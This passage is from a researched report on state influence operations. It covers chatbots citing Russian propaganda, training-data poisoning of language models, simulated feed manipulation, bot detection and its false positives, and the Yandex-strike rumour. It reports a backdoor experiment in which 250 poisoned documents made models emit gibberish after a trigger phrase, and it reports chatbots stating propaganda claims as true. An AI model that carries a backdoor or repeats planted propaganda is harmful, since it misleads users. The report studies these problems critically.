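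Other tests in 2026 gave less reassuring results. The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that Prigozhin founded, and collected about 3,000 answers. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of the answers treated the group's material as legitimate or endorsed it, and 52% rejected the claims. Some of the models were old by then. OpenAI said its model in the test had been retired and had never been part of the public ChatGPT.

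GDI tested only known data voids and found the highest rates. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. GDI counts a claim as repeated even when the chatbot warns that it is unconfirmed. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because GDI chose questions for which good sources were missing. A broader audit, *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), found that most sources cited by four assistants were highly credible.

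Newer chatbot versions don't always do better. In May 2025, NewsGuard got false information from Claude on 3 of 45 prompts about Pravda's claims. Claude did worse when NewsGuard tested it on Russian claims again in 2026, and it accepted a fabricated report in the French magazine Le Point as real.

Blocking known propaganda sites solves only part of the problem. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, and the number of searches that returned any of them fell from 30 out of 34 to one. The answers agreed with the false claims about as often as before, although 34 searches are too few to rule out a modest effect. The claims can survive because other sites carry them. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained coders to read 2,183 search results in nine languages, and found that a blocklist missed most pages supporting Russian propaganda because mainstream sites also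 published such material.

### Does the network change what models learn?

A chatbot could also repeat a claim that its model learned in training, without finding it online. The American Sunlight Project calls attempts to cause this "LLM grooming", after large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A company can block a site from its chatbot's searches in a day but can't easily remove what a model has already learned.

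There is strong evidence that chatbots retrieve the pages when answering questions, since they link to them and repeat claims too recent to be in their training data. The evidence on training shows only that Pravda articles have entered an archive that many developers draw on. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that this public web archive, Common Crawl, held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release contains about two billion items, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up one item in 50,000. Developers also filter the archive before using it.

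DFRLab then gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, the opening of an RT article about American "biolabs" in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word, which is good evidence that it had trained on the text. It couldn't reproduce text from a Doppelganger campaign site, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab couldn't test Pravda this way because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. The test also doesn't show whether the model would repeat an article's claims as fact when answering a question.

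DFRLab cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The experiment doesn't show that 250 articles could change a model's account of a war.

The best evidence that state media can shift chatbots' answers through training comes from China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large training dataset shared long passages with state-coordinated news. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. The researchers then trained a small open-weight model further on news scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

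This shows that the mechanism works, but under conditions that Pravda doesn't have in English. China's government controls much of what appears in Chinese, and the model had seen little Chinese text before the extra training. Waight and colleagues consider the influence so far to be indirect and unintentional. Smaller languages may be more exposed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Pravda publishes in languages such as Georgian and Catalan, where its articles have less competition than in English.

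Some developers already remove such sites from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model built for European languages, reports removing the Pravda network and domains under EU sanctions. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of Pravda's influence. Such a test would involve asking a model trained on data from 2025 or later, with web search switched off, about claims that appear only on Pravda's sites.

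## How far fake engagement changes what people see and believe

For a fake account to change anyone's mind about a war, it must post or react, the ranking must change as a result, and a real person must see the content. That person may then pass it on, and each of these steps needs separate evidence.

| Claim | What could establish it | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts were active | Platform records, or patterns in the accounts' posts | Strong for many networks |
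| The ranking responded | The same feed or list with and without the fake engagement | Measured for Turkish trend lists, only simulated for feeds |
| Real people saw the posts | Records of what appeared on people's screens | View counts that may include bots, and estimates of possible audiences |
| Real people passed them on | Reposts and mentions by genuine accounts | Mixed |
| People changed their minds | Surveys of the same people before and after, or a randomised experiment | No change detected in the 2016 US election, apparently untested in war |

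A platform could test the second claim directly by taking a day's data, deleting every action by accounts it later removed as fake, and rerunning the ranking to see which posts real users would have received instead. No platform appears to have published such a comparison, so researchers outside the companies use simulations.

### A simulated network of 10,000 people

*Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simulation called SimSoM. It contains about 500 fake accounts and 10,006 ordinary users, whose follower links come from real Twitter accounts in June 2017. Each feed holds the 15 most recent messages from accounts the user follows. At each step, a user either writes a new message or reposts one from the feed, with equal probability.

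Every message has a quality, which stands for things such as accuracy, and an appeal, which stands for how much people want to share it. Both run from 0 to 1. In ordinary users' messages the two are unrelated, while fake accounts' messages always have a quality of 0. Quality plays no part in what users repost:

chance of reposting a message = (appeal × engagement × recency) ÷ (sum of the same product for all messages in the feed)

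Engagement here is the number of times the accounts a user follows have shared a message. Suppose a feed holds two equally recent messages. One is an accurate report with an appeal of 0.4, shared once. The other is a fabrication with an appeal of 0.2, shared by four fake accounts the user follows. Multiplying appeal by engagement gives 0.4 for the report and 0.8 for the fabrication, so the user reposts the fabrication two times out of three.

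The researchers varied three tactics. Infiltration is the probability that an ordinary user follows any given fake account. To test appealing content, they gave some or all of the fake messages the maximum appeal of 1. To test flooding, they had fake accounts share each message up to 64 times. The last column below gives the average quality of messages in ordinary users' feeds, as a percentage of the average without fake accounts.

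| Infiltration | Fake messages with maximum appeal | Shares of each fake message | Quality of feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 64 | Under 70% |
| 1% | All | 1 | About 70% |
| 10% | None | 1 | Under 50% |
| 10% | None | 64 | 40% |
| 10% | All | 1 | 40% |
| 10% | All | 64 | 30% |

Fake messages have no quality, so these percentages are roughly the share of the feed left for genuine messages. At 10% infiltration, an ordinary user follows about 50 fake accounts and 180 real ones, so 22% of the accounts they follow are fake. Messages from fake accounts still fill more than half the feed, because other ordinary users repost them too.

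However, 10% is a very high level of infiltration, because each fake account would need about 1,000 followers in a community of 10,000 people. The Iranian network aimed at Americans had roughly 2,000 Instagram followers per account, but those followers could come from anywhere on the platform. At 1%, each user follows about five fake accounts, which seems more realistic for a community that an operator has worked on for months. In an earlier version of the model, from *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019), quality dropped abruptly at about 1%.

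Fake accounts did less total damage when they targeted influential users, or people on one side of politics, than when they gained followers at random, because their messages stayed within one part of the network. But this result depends on averaging across all users. An operator who wants to demoralise soldiers' families doesn't need to reach other users, and the targeted users did end up with worse feeds.

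SimSoM fits the Twitter of 2017 better than the X of 2026. Its users see only what the accounts they follow have posted or shared, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that recommending posts from strangers could change which tactics work. Flooding raises share counts, which X's current scoring formula doesn't include. The simulated users never unfollow or block anyone. They are also modelled on people who had each shared at least one link to a low-quality source, so they were probably easier to fool than most. The model simulates how messages spread but doesn't represent what users believe.

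### Simulated recommenders

*CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026), a newer simulation, covers recommendations from strangers. It started from public records of people's news reading, film ratings and music listening. In the main tests, 200 simulated users received lists of ten recommendations over 30 rounds. The researchers ran each test with and without coordinated accounts promoting 40 of the 1,000 items, and compared the share of places those items took in other users' lists. For example, if the items held 4% of places without the campaign and 51% with it, the gain would be 47 percentage points.

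That was the largest gain, and it came in the music data with a recommender that ranked items by popularity. The same kind of ranking gave a gain of 14 points in the film data. When the recommender picked items at random, the gain was close to zero, as expected if the campaign works through the ranking.

A recommender that learned from who had engaged with what was much harder to manipulate. Fake profiles equal to 15% of users had essentially no effect on it, and at 25% the promoted film gained about 3.5 points. Profiles that engaged only with the promoted film had almost no effect, however many there were. This supports the earlier deduction that bots without links to real people's interests are mostly recommended to one another. No operator could supply a quarter of X's users, but a network might reach that share among accounts discussing one village.

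Li and colleagues didn't calibrate their simulated users against real behaviour, so the sizes of these gains shouldn't be applied to any real platform. This problem is worse for estimates of belief change. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) simulates whole campaigns with up to 100,000 agents, but settings in the model determine how the agents' beliefs change. The simulation can show where a campaign's messages would go under those settings, but not whether they would persuade people.

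### What audits of X's feed have measured

Audits observe a real feed from outside, usually by comparing the ranked version with a chronological one. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared X's For You feed with its Following feed for the same users:

amplification = (share of posts in For You − share in Following) ÷ share in Following

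If political posts made up 10% of the Following feed and 14% of For You, the amplification would be 40%. The audit found that For You showed significantly more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts than Following, but not significantly more left-leaning ones. X amplified right-leaning posts for users of every political leaning, which suggests that its system favours them in general and isn't just matching people's tastes.

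Before Elon Musk's changes to Twitter, its ranking algorithm seems to have had only a modest effect on what people saw. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) found that ranking altered how much partisan and low-quality material people saw during the 2022 US midterm elections, but that these effects were small compared with the differences between people who followed left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) summarises four more audits. One found a right-leaning bias in the feeds of new accounts during the 2024 presidential election, and another found that the algorithm amplified low-credibility content.

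These results all concern the ranking as a whole, and none isolates the effect of fake accounts. Bots that liked right-leaning posts could have caused some of the tilt, but so could enthusiastic real users or a formula that rewards angry replies. Researchers could isolate the effect of fake engagement by buying likes for a random half of a set of harmless posts and comparing the views each half received. That would break X's rules and manipulate the feeds of people who hadn't agreed to take part.

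A sudden disappearance of fake accounts could also help show how much they influence what people see and believe. In October 2026, many people thought this had happened. Viral posts claimed that Ukrainian strikes on data centres owned by Yandex, a Russian technology company, had silenced Russian bots. The claims involved the German party AfD, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and Reform UK. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity. DiResta (2026) also concluded in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that the evidence didn't support the story, and noted that such claims are becoming harder to check as researchers lose access to data.

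### Who saw Russian posts in 2016

The most detailed study of exposure and belief is about an election. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 presidential campaign and collected the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. They counted users as exposed to those posts even if they scrolled past them or didn't open the app that day.

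In the last month before the vote, the average respondent was exposed to about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. That average is misleading because the typical respondent was exposed to none, while 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of all exposure to the Russian posts. On the study's figures, each of those roughly 15 people would have had more than a hundred Russian posts a day in their timeline, so they presumably followed a great many accounts.

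The same data can produce a far more alarming number, 32 million American users "potentially exposed". About 63% of respondents had at least one Russian post in their timeline over eight months, and the estimate applies that share to an estimated 51 million American users. Both figures are correct, but the 32 million figure is very weak evidence of how much anyone saw.

Most exposure came through reposts, usually by ordinary accounts that the respondents followed. By election day, reposts made up 75% to 80% of exposure. But during the invasion of Ukraine, people rarely reposted bots. One possible reason is that the Russian accounts of 2016 included personas run by people, who could write posts that Americans wanted to share. Only a few succeeded, since 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the exposure.

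*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* tried to measure how far coordinated accounts draw real people into sharing, using 49,331 tweets from the 2019 British election campaign that such accounts had reposted. These accounts reposted sooner than others and were followed by slightly more reposts. The difference may be due to timing, since an early repost leaves more time for others to follow. The researchers also had to reconstruct who had picked up a tweet from whom, because Twitter's data don't record it. Some of the coordinated accounts may have belonged to sincere party supporters.

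The study also found that links between coordinated and outside accounts levelled off at about half of all the links in a chain of reposts. Past that point, adding more coordinated accounts didn't bring in more outside accounts.

Lou and colleagues reported that, among articles from low-credibility sites, those with twice as many tweets from bots tended to have more than twice as many from humans. Fact-checking articles showed no such pattern. The bots may have led more humans to share the articles, or picked articles that were already spreading quickly.

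### Did the posts change anyone's mind?

Eady and colleagues surveyed the same people before the main campaign and again just before the vote. Respondents gave their views on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also placed the two candidates on each issue and said which they preferred. The researchers tested whether people with more Russian posts in their timelines moved further towards Trump or came to see the candidates as further apart. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or votes.

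A null result can also mean that a study was too small to detect an effect, so the researchers calculated which effects their data could rule out. For 17 of the 18 measures of issue positions and polarisation, they could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations, but not smaller ones. If answers to a question typically vary by 30 points, 0.2 standard deviations is 6 points.

The estimated effect on voting was a 0.18 percentage point fall in support for Trump, with a plausible range from a 1.15-point fall to a 0.78-point rise. The top of that range is about the size of Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, though Hillary Clinton would have needed several other states as well to win the election.

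The estimates depend heavily on the few people with high exposure, who were mostly strong Republicans and likely to vote for Trump anyway. If the posts had reached undecided voters instead, the result might have been different. The researchers also couldn't assign exposure at random, so they don't present their estimates as causal.

Experiments can control what people see, but they have tested changes to feeds, not fake accounts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites a Facebook experiment in which users saw less content from like-minded sources, with no measurable change in their attitudes. It also cites a field experiment in which the news an algorithm showed people did affect how they felt about the other political side.

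It's hard to say how much of this applies to war. An American in 2016 had heard about both candidates for months. Someone trying to find out at 5 a.m. whether the army is abandoning their city lacks that background and might be easier to mislead. But people under attack may be quicker to dismiss anything that sounds like the enemy. No published study appears to have linked people's feeds to repeated surveys during a war.

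### Eleven stories about Zelenskyy

The nearest wartime equivalent is a paper by Clemson researchers that measures what people talked about. Two of them, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, described it in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). The team followed 11 false stories from Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents scandals and spreads them through social media influencers. In one, Zelenskyy bought a villa in Egypt. In another, his wife spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery in New York.

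Such details made the stories easy to trace. For example, hardly any posts mentioned both Zelenskyy and Cartier before the story of the invented Cartier purchase appeared, and it is difficult to discuss that story without using the word "Cartier". The researchers therefore measured what share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy also contained each story's keyword, before and after the story came out. In the week after its release, a story accounted for an average of about 8% of all posts about him.

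The near-zero starting point makes this unusually good evidence that a campaign changed a public conversation. But the 8% includes the campaign's own posts, any fake replies, and posts by people debunking or mocking the story. It also comes from well-documented stories, so it may reflect the campaign's successes better than its typical output. The researchers also tracked Google searches for the stories, which are a better sign of curiosity because an operator gains little by faking them.

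Linvill argues that Storm-1516 isn't mainly trying to change beliefs. If politicians think voters care about Zelenskyy's supposed yacht, they may hesitate to approve more aid, even if few voters believe he owns one. This is plausible, but testing it would take evidence from the politicians, such as interviews or records of what their staff told them, rather than a count of posts.

### How investigators rate impact

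Investigators rarely have surveys or feed data, so many rate an operation by how far it travels. The best-known method is the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later worked at Meta and OpenAI, published in 2020. It has six categories:

1. The operation stays within one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms.
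3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media outside social media repeat it.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

An outsider can usually establish these things from public material. A common scale also makes it easier to dismiss a network that merely looks big, such as a thousand accounts that only repost one another, which stays in category 1.

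The scale measures how broadly content spreads, though, not how many people see it. The TikTok video about the Ukrainian defence minister had 1.7 million views, but it would rate no higher than 2 if it had stayed on TikTok. Similarly, the 4 that OpenAI gave to articles by the invented journalists doesn't show how many people read them. Even a 6 doesn't prove that content had an effect, since a call for violence qualifies even if everyone ignores it.

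### The case that effects are small

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, reviewed behavioural research and argued that, contrary to common claims in public debate, the average person sees little false or harmful content, ranking isn't the main reason people see it, and social media isn't a leading cause of wider problems such as polarisation. The 2016 data fit the first point well. The people whom fake accounts do reach tend to agree with them already.

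Much of the impression that influence campaigns have large effects comes from counting what operators produce. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, describes Iranian state propagandists who used the AI model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova who used it to write articles. She accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says it is still an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, likewise found that AI had made production faster and larger in scale. An operator who goes from 100 articles a day to 10,000 has increased output, but may not have changed what people see or believe.

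Contractors also have reasons to exaggerate what fake accounts can do. Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, told Lawfare that one reason so many firms run influence operations is a collective fear of such operations. Governments will pay for fake accounts if they believe the accounts can win wars, and the firms they hire have little interest in correcting that belief.

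### Effects that surveys of opinion would miss

The first reply to this case is that a campaign can mislead millions of people by misleading a few journalists or officials, as happened when news organisations republished the fake Evin Prison video. In 2016, respondents had 106 news posts and 4 Russian posts a day in their timelines. If just 4% of the news posts had repeated a Russian claim, people would have met such claims about as often through the news as through the Russian accounts, but the study would not have counted those news posts as exposure to the campaign. The evidence for this route so far consists mainly of individual cases, which show that it happens but not how often.

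Fake accounts might also change what people think others believe. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* warns of "fabricated grassroots consensus", in which many invented people appear to have reached the same view independently. A Ukrainian who supports conscription might stop saying so after seeing hundreds of comments against it, without having changed their mind. Eady and colleagues wouldn't have detected this, because they asked people about their own views and where the candidates stood, not what they thought most Americans believed. Li and colleagues cite some experimental support for the mechanism, from studies in which visible popularity made popular items more popular. Whether fake comments do this to opinions about a war is untested. A survey could find out fairly cheaply by asking people to guess how many of their neighbours support the war effort and comparing the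 guesses with the true figure.

Reactions to an operation can also do damage. The Yandex rumour spread because many people were ready to believe that supporters of parties they disliked were Russian bots. Most of those supporters are presumably real, and a voter who dismisses them as fake misjudges public opinion as badly as one fooled by a bot network. Eady and colleagues similarly suggest that the debate over Russian interference in 2016 may have harmed trust in American elections more than the tweets did.

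The argument for small effects is weakest in occupied territory, because it relies on people having plenty of other information, such as the 25 news posts for every Russian one in American timelines. An occupying army can shut down local newspapers, replace television channels and block websites, so the automated comments that DFRLab found in Telegram channels for occupied parts of Ukraine may have much less to compete with. Someone who reads that Kyiv has given up on the region, and sees a dozen apparent neighbours agree, may have no safe way to check. But nobody seems to have measured the effect on beliefs in these areas, and an ordinary survey couldn't do it reliably, because people under occupation have good reason not to tell a stranger what they think.

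## Telling automated accounts from people

Every count of bots depends on someone deciding which accounts are automated. This is true of both DFRLab's count of 3,634 Telegram accounts in occupied Ukraine and the estimate that bots wrote 60 to 80 per cent of tweets about the 2022 invasion. A platform can check the device and internet address behind an account, but outside researchers usually see only its profile and posts. On Twitter, they most often used Botometer, a tool that researchers at Indiana University launched in 2014 as BotOrNot.

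### From labelled examples to a score

Botometer is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. Its developers gathered accounts that people had already labelled as bots or as human. The bots included spammers, purchased followers and openly automated accounts. From each account's profile and recent tweets, the program calculated more than a thousand features of several kinds:

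- **Profile:** the account's age, its number of followers, and whether it has a picture.
- **Timing:** the gaps between posts, and whether the account ever seems to sleep.
- **Text:** the length of tweets, the kinds of words in them and their emotional tone.
- **Network:** which accounts it reposts and mentions, and what those accounts are like.

None of these features proves automation, so Botometer combines them using a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions learned from a random sample of the training accounts. A tree might check whether an account is less than a month old and then whether it posts more than 100 times a day. If most of the training accounts that met both conditions were bots, the tree classifies the account as a bot. If 62 of 100 trees do so, the score is 0.62. The fourth version, from 2020, used separate forests for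 different types of bot, which produced the six scores in the study by Smart and colleagues.

A score of 0.62 doesn't mean a 62% chance that the account is a bot, because bots were far more common among the training examples than on Twitter. The developers offered a second number that adjusts for this, but many researchers chose a threshold and called every account above it a bot. The two Ukraine studies used 0.43 and 0.5. A lower threshold catches more bots but also mislabels more people as bots.

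Botometer stopped scoring new activity in 2023, after Twitter ended free access to its data. The scores it still provides use only data from before June of that year, so they can't show how accounts behaved during the wars in Gaza and Iran.

### Why half the flagged accounts can be people

Even a fairly accurate detector can flag more people than bots when bots are rare. If 5% of 1,000,000 accounts are bots, a detector that catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 5% of the people will flag 45,000 bots and 47,500 people.

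| | Bots | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 45,000 | 47,500 | 92,500 |
| Not flagged | 5,000 | 902,500 | 907,500 |

Fewer than half of the flagged accounts (48.6%) are bots because, although the detector mislabels only one person in twenty, people outnumber bots nineteen to one. If just 1% of all accounts were bots, the share of flagged accounts that are bots would fall to about 15%.

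A stricter threshold flags fewer people by mistake but misses more bots. If it cut the false positives to 0.5% of people but caught only 60% of the bots, the detector would flag 30,000 bots and 4,750 people. About 86% of the flagged accounts would then be bots, but 20,000 bots would go undetected.

A researcher who reported the flagged share in the original example would put bots at 9.25% of accounts, nearly double the true figure. This is easy to correct if the error rates are known:

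true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (share of bots caught − false positive rate)

In the example, that is (9.25% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 5%. But the error rates for a particular war, language and month are rarely known. Geissler and colleagues flagged 20.28% of pro-Russian accounts in 2022. The true share would be about 18% with the error rates in the example, but about 7% if Botometer wrongly flagged 15% of people instead of 5%.

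False positives can also distort comparisons between groups. If 5% of accounts in each of two countries are bots, a detector that catches 90% of bots but wrongly flags 5% of people in one country and 15% in the other would report bot rates of 9.25% and 18.75%. A researcher might mistake the difference for evidence of a targeted campaign. Different error rates could also explain the gap between India and South Africa in the Ukraine data.

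### Why estimates of bot shares vary

Published estimates of the share of accounts that are automated differ widely. Rodič cites 9% to 15% for social media accounts in general and 71% for accounts discussing certain low-value stocks. Rodič also cites a rise from 7.1% to 9.9% in Germany around the 2017 election. Twitter told US regulators for years that fewer than 5% of its daily users were fake or spam accounts.

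Some of this variation is real, since a scheme to push up a share price is likely to attract more bots than a discussion of gardening. Estimates also depend on whether a study counts accounts or posts. In a study of low-credibility news that Rodič cites, bots made up 6% of the sampled accounts that shared it but posted 31% of the tweets.

Old training data is another cause. Classifiers learn from examples of past bots, and operators have since changed their methods. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets for Twitter Bot Detection* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) showed that the way researchers tested detectors had hidden this problem. On most public datasets, a few simple yes-or-no rules did nearly as well as the most advanced methods. The rules worked because of how each dataset had been put together, and detectors trained on some datasets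 did poorly on others. A detector with a reported accuracy of 99% may therefore have learned only to recognise one old collection of spammers.

Language causes errors too. Many of Botometer's text features were designed for English, and its separate score that ignores them uses less information. This seriously limits Botometer's use in wars where most posts are in Ukrainian, Russian, Arabic, Hebrew or Persian.

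People run some fake accounts themselves. An Internet Research Agency employee who typed 200 comments in a shift was deceiving readers, but a tool that detects automation should class that account as human. A volunteer who spends the night reposting air-raid warnings from a new account may look very much like a bot. An estimate of automation therefore can't be used as an estimate of deception, and the two may differ more than usual in wartime.

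### Critics of Botometer and its developers' answer

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (2020), Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts already known to be bots or humans. They collected scores over three months for three sets of bots and two of humans, in English and German. The scores were imprecise, and more so in German. They also changed over time, so the same account could be classified as a bot one month and a human another. Even very cautious thresholds didn't prevent this.

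For *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil manually checked hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as social bots, meaning automated accounts that imitate people to manipulate opinion. They found no social bots among them. Most of the accounts clearly belonged to ordinary people using Twitter in unremarkable ways. Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that the studies had investigated false positives.

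Their result is hard to dismiss, because it is what we would expect from the base-rate example if bots are very rare. But someone reading an account's posts may not recognise a well-made persona, and can't inspect accounts that Twitter has already deleted. The result also doesn't rule out automated networks. Elmas and colleagues identified the accounts behind Turkey's fake trends by finding that they posted and deleted tweets in unison, without having to judge whether each account looked human.

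Botometer's developers accept that it makes mistakes. In *Botometer 101* (2022), a guide for social scientists, Kai-Cheng Yang, Emilio Ferrara and Filippo Menczer advise researchers to compare the full distribution of scores between groups instead of relying on one threshold, to use the language-independent score for accounts that don't write in English, and to check a sample by hand. The advice is sensible, but comparing scores works only if the tool makes similar errors in both groups. Hand-checking would help most with the obvious mistakes that Gallwitz and Kreil found. If 80 of 100 flagged accounts prove to belong to real people, the researcher knows not to publish the total.

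### When a language model writes the posts

Older bots often gave themselves away by repeating the same text, but a language model can easily vary the wording. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, a 2023 study by Yang and Menczer of the Observatory on Social Media, describes an early example. More than a thousand fake Twitter accounts used ChatGPT to write posts and replies. They used stolen pictures, replied to and reposted one another, and promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news sites. The network had no apparent connection to a war.

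Yang and Menczer found the network because its operators carelessly let their software post ChatGPT's refusals along with everything else. These refusals often included the phrase "as an AI language model", so the researchers searched Twitter for it and then separated the suspicious accounts from people who were quoting the chatbot. This method finds only networks whose operators make the same mistake, so it can't show how many others existed.

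Programs designed to recognise AI-written text couldn't tell these accounts from human ones. Tweets are hard to classify because they are so short. When OpenAI released a text classifier in January 2023, it warned that the tool was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, several times the length of an ordinary tweet. In OpenAI's tests on longer texts, the classifier caught 26% of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. At those rates, if 5% of texts were AI-written, only about 13% of the flagged texts would be AI-written. OpenAI withdrew the tool in July 2023.

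In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng and colleagues (2024) had language models rewrite bots' posts and alter other details, which cut the performance of existing detectors by up to 29.6%. In the same study, language models trained to detect bots on only 1,000 labelled accounts beat the best earlier methods by up to 9.1%. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) put accounts driven by a language model into a simulated social network alongside data from real users. Detectors that had worked well on older bots did worse on these accounts.

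Both studies used bots that researchers had built, which may be easier or harder to catch than those of a military contractor. A case from Reddit suggests that readers of a real forum don't reliably notice such accounts either. Over several months, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-written accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in a debating forum without telling its members. According to the researchers, no member raised the possibility that AI had written the comments. The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Few readers had reason to be suspicious, so this wasn't a fair test of whether people can spot such accounts when they try.

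When a detector catches fewer bots, false positives also make up a larger share of the accounts it flags. If the detector in the base-rate example caught 60% of bots instead of 90%, while still flagging 5% of people, only 39% of the accounts it flagged would be bots. For AI-written accounts, investigators therefore tend to rely on what several accounts do together (see the next section). The network Yang and Menczer studied was still detectable from its accounts' coordination when their text didn't show that they were automated.

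### Did strikes on Yandex silence Russian bots?

The rumour that strikes on Yandex had silenced Russia's bots grew out of Ukrainian drone attacks on three of the company's data centres in October 2026, at Sasovo on the 8th, in the Kaluga region on the 9th and at Vladimir on the 11th. The next day President Zelenskyy told a conference in Warsaw that there were fewer bots and that it was "a little easier to breathe" on social media, as Allnutt reported in *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence* (2026). His office later told the BBC that he had meant the general mood, not a measured decline, according to InternetUA.

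The main evidence was a real chart from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and publishes statistics on internet traffic. By 11 October, the automated requests it recorded from Yandex's network had dropped to 0.4% of their earlier high. But *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* (Holnburger, 2026) explains that the chart counted website visits by "verified bots", programs with known operators. Yandex's were mostly crawlers, which collect pages for its search engine, and they stopped when Yandex went offline. A fake AfD supporter on X would not have appeared in the chart. One version with 674,000 views nevertheless placed Reform UK's logo beside it.

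Graphika tested the claims against communities of accounts it already monitored. On Sunday 11 October, accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, down from 42,040 a week earlier, and the number of active accounts fell from 1,037 to 1,022. The 4% fall in posts was unremarkable, because over the previous 11 weeks the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. None of the communities named in the viral posts had lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters.

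This is strong evidence against a mass disappearance. Graphika's figures show no drop like the one in a chart shared by a Czech member of the European Parliament, in which activity around the AfD fell by 30% and then 56%. The chart named no source or platform.

They can't rule out a smaller effect. If Russian-run accounts had written 5% of the posts in these communities, losing all of them would have removed about 2,100 posts, well within the usual variation. Real supporters discussing the strikes could also have filled the gap. The AfD count also covers only posts, so it can't show whether bots that only like or view them disappeared. InternetUA, citing the website Futurism, reports that the daily average for likes on Elon Musk's posts fell to about 11,000 and then 8,000, from between 17,000 and 81,000 earlier in October. Two days of likes are weak evidence, since some posts are simply less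 popular.

The finding about Western communities also doesn't apply everywhere. Graphika saw the clearest declines in Russian-speaking spaces, and Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation reported much larger ones. According to Texty, the Center studied 26 topics in Ukrainian online discussion and found that posts by suspicious accounts on Facebook and Telegram fell by 83.6% on 8 October and by 42.6% on 12 October. Posts did not fall sharply after the strike in Kaluga, which only damaged the data centre, whereas the other two strikes shut theirs down completely. This fits the idea that some accounts depended on Yandex. But by 10 and 11 October posts had risen above their level of 7 October, so either the operators recovered within days or something else had caused the dip. The Center is also part of a government at war with Russia, and the accuracy of its count depends on how well it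 identified suspicious accounts.

A Ukrainian group, CAT-UA, found a more limited change. On 8 and 11 October, pro-Kremlin messaging fell on three of the five topics the group followed, according to *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?* (Vivdych, 2026). The fall could have come from bots, but also from real people in Russia who had lost access to Yandex's services.

LetsData, a company that monitors disinformation, looked instead at Russia-linked networks it was already tracking. These networks kept to their usual weekly rhythm, as Vivdych reported in *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes* (2026). One of them had moved from fake copies of the German newspaper Die Welt to a fake site of the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform. Tracking known networks avoids guessing which accounts are bots, but it misses networks LetsData hadn't found. Many networks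 that serve the Kremlin also operate outside Russia, as Deilmann (2026) points out in *Gekaufte Mehrheit*, and would have had no obvious reason to stop.

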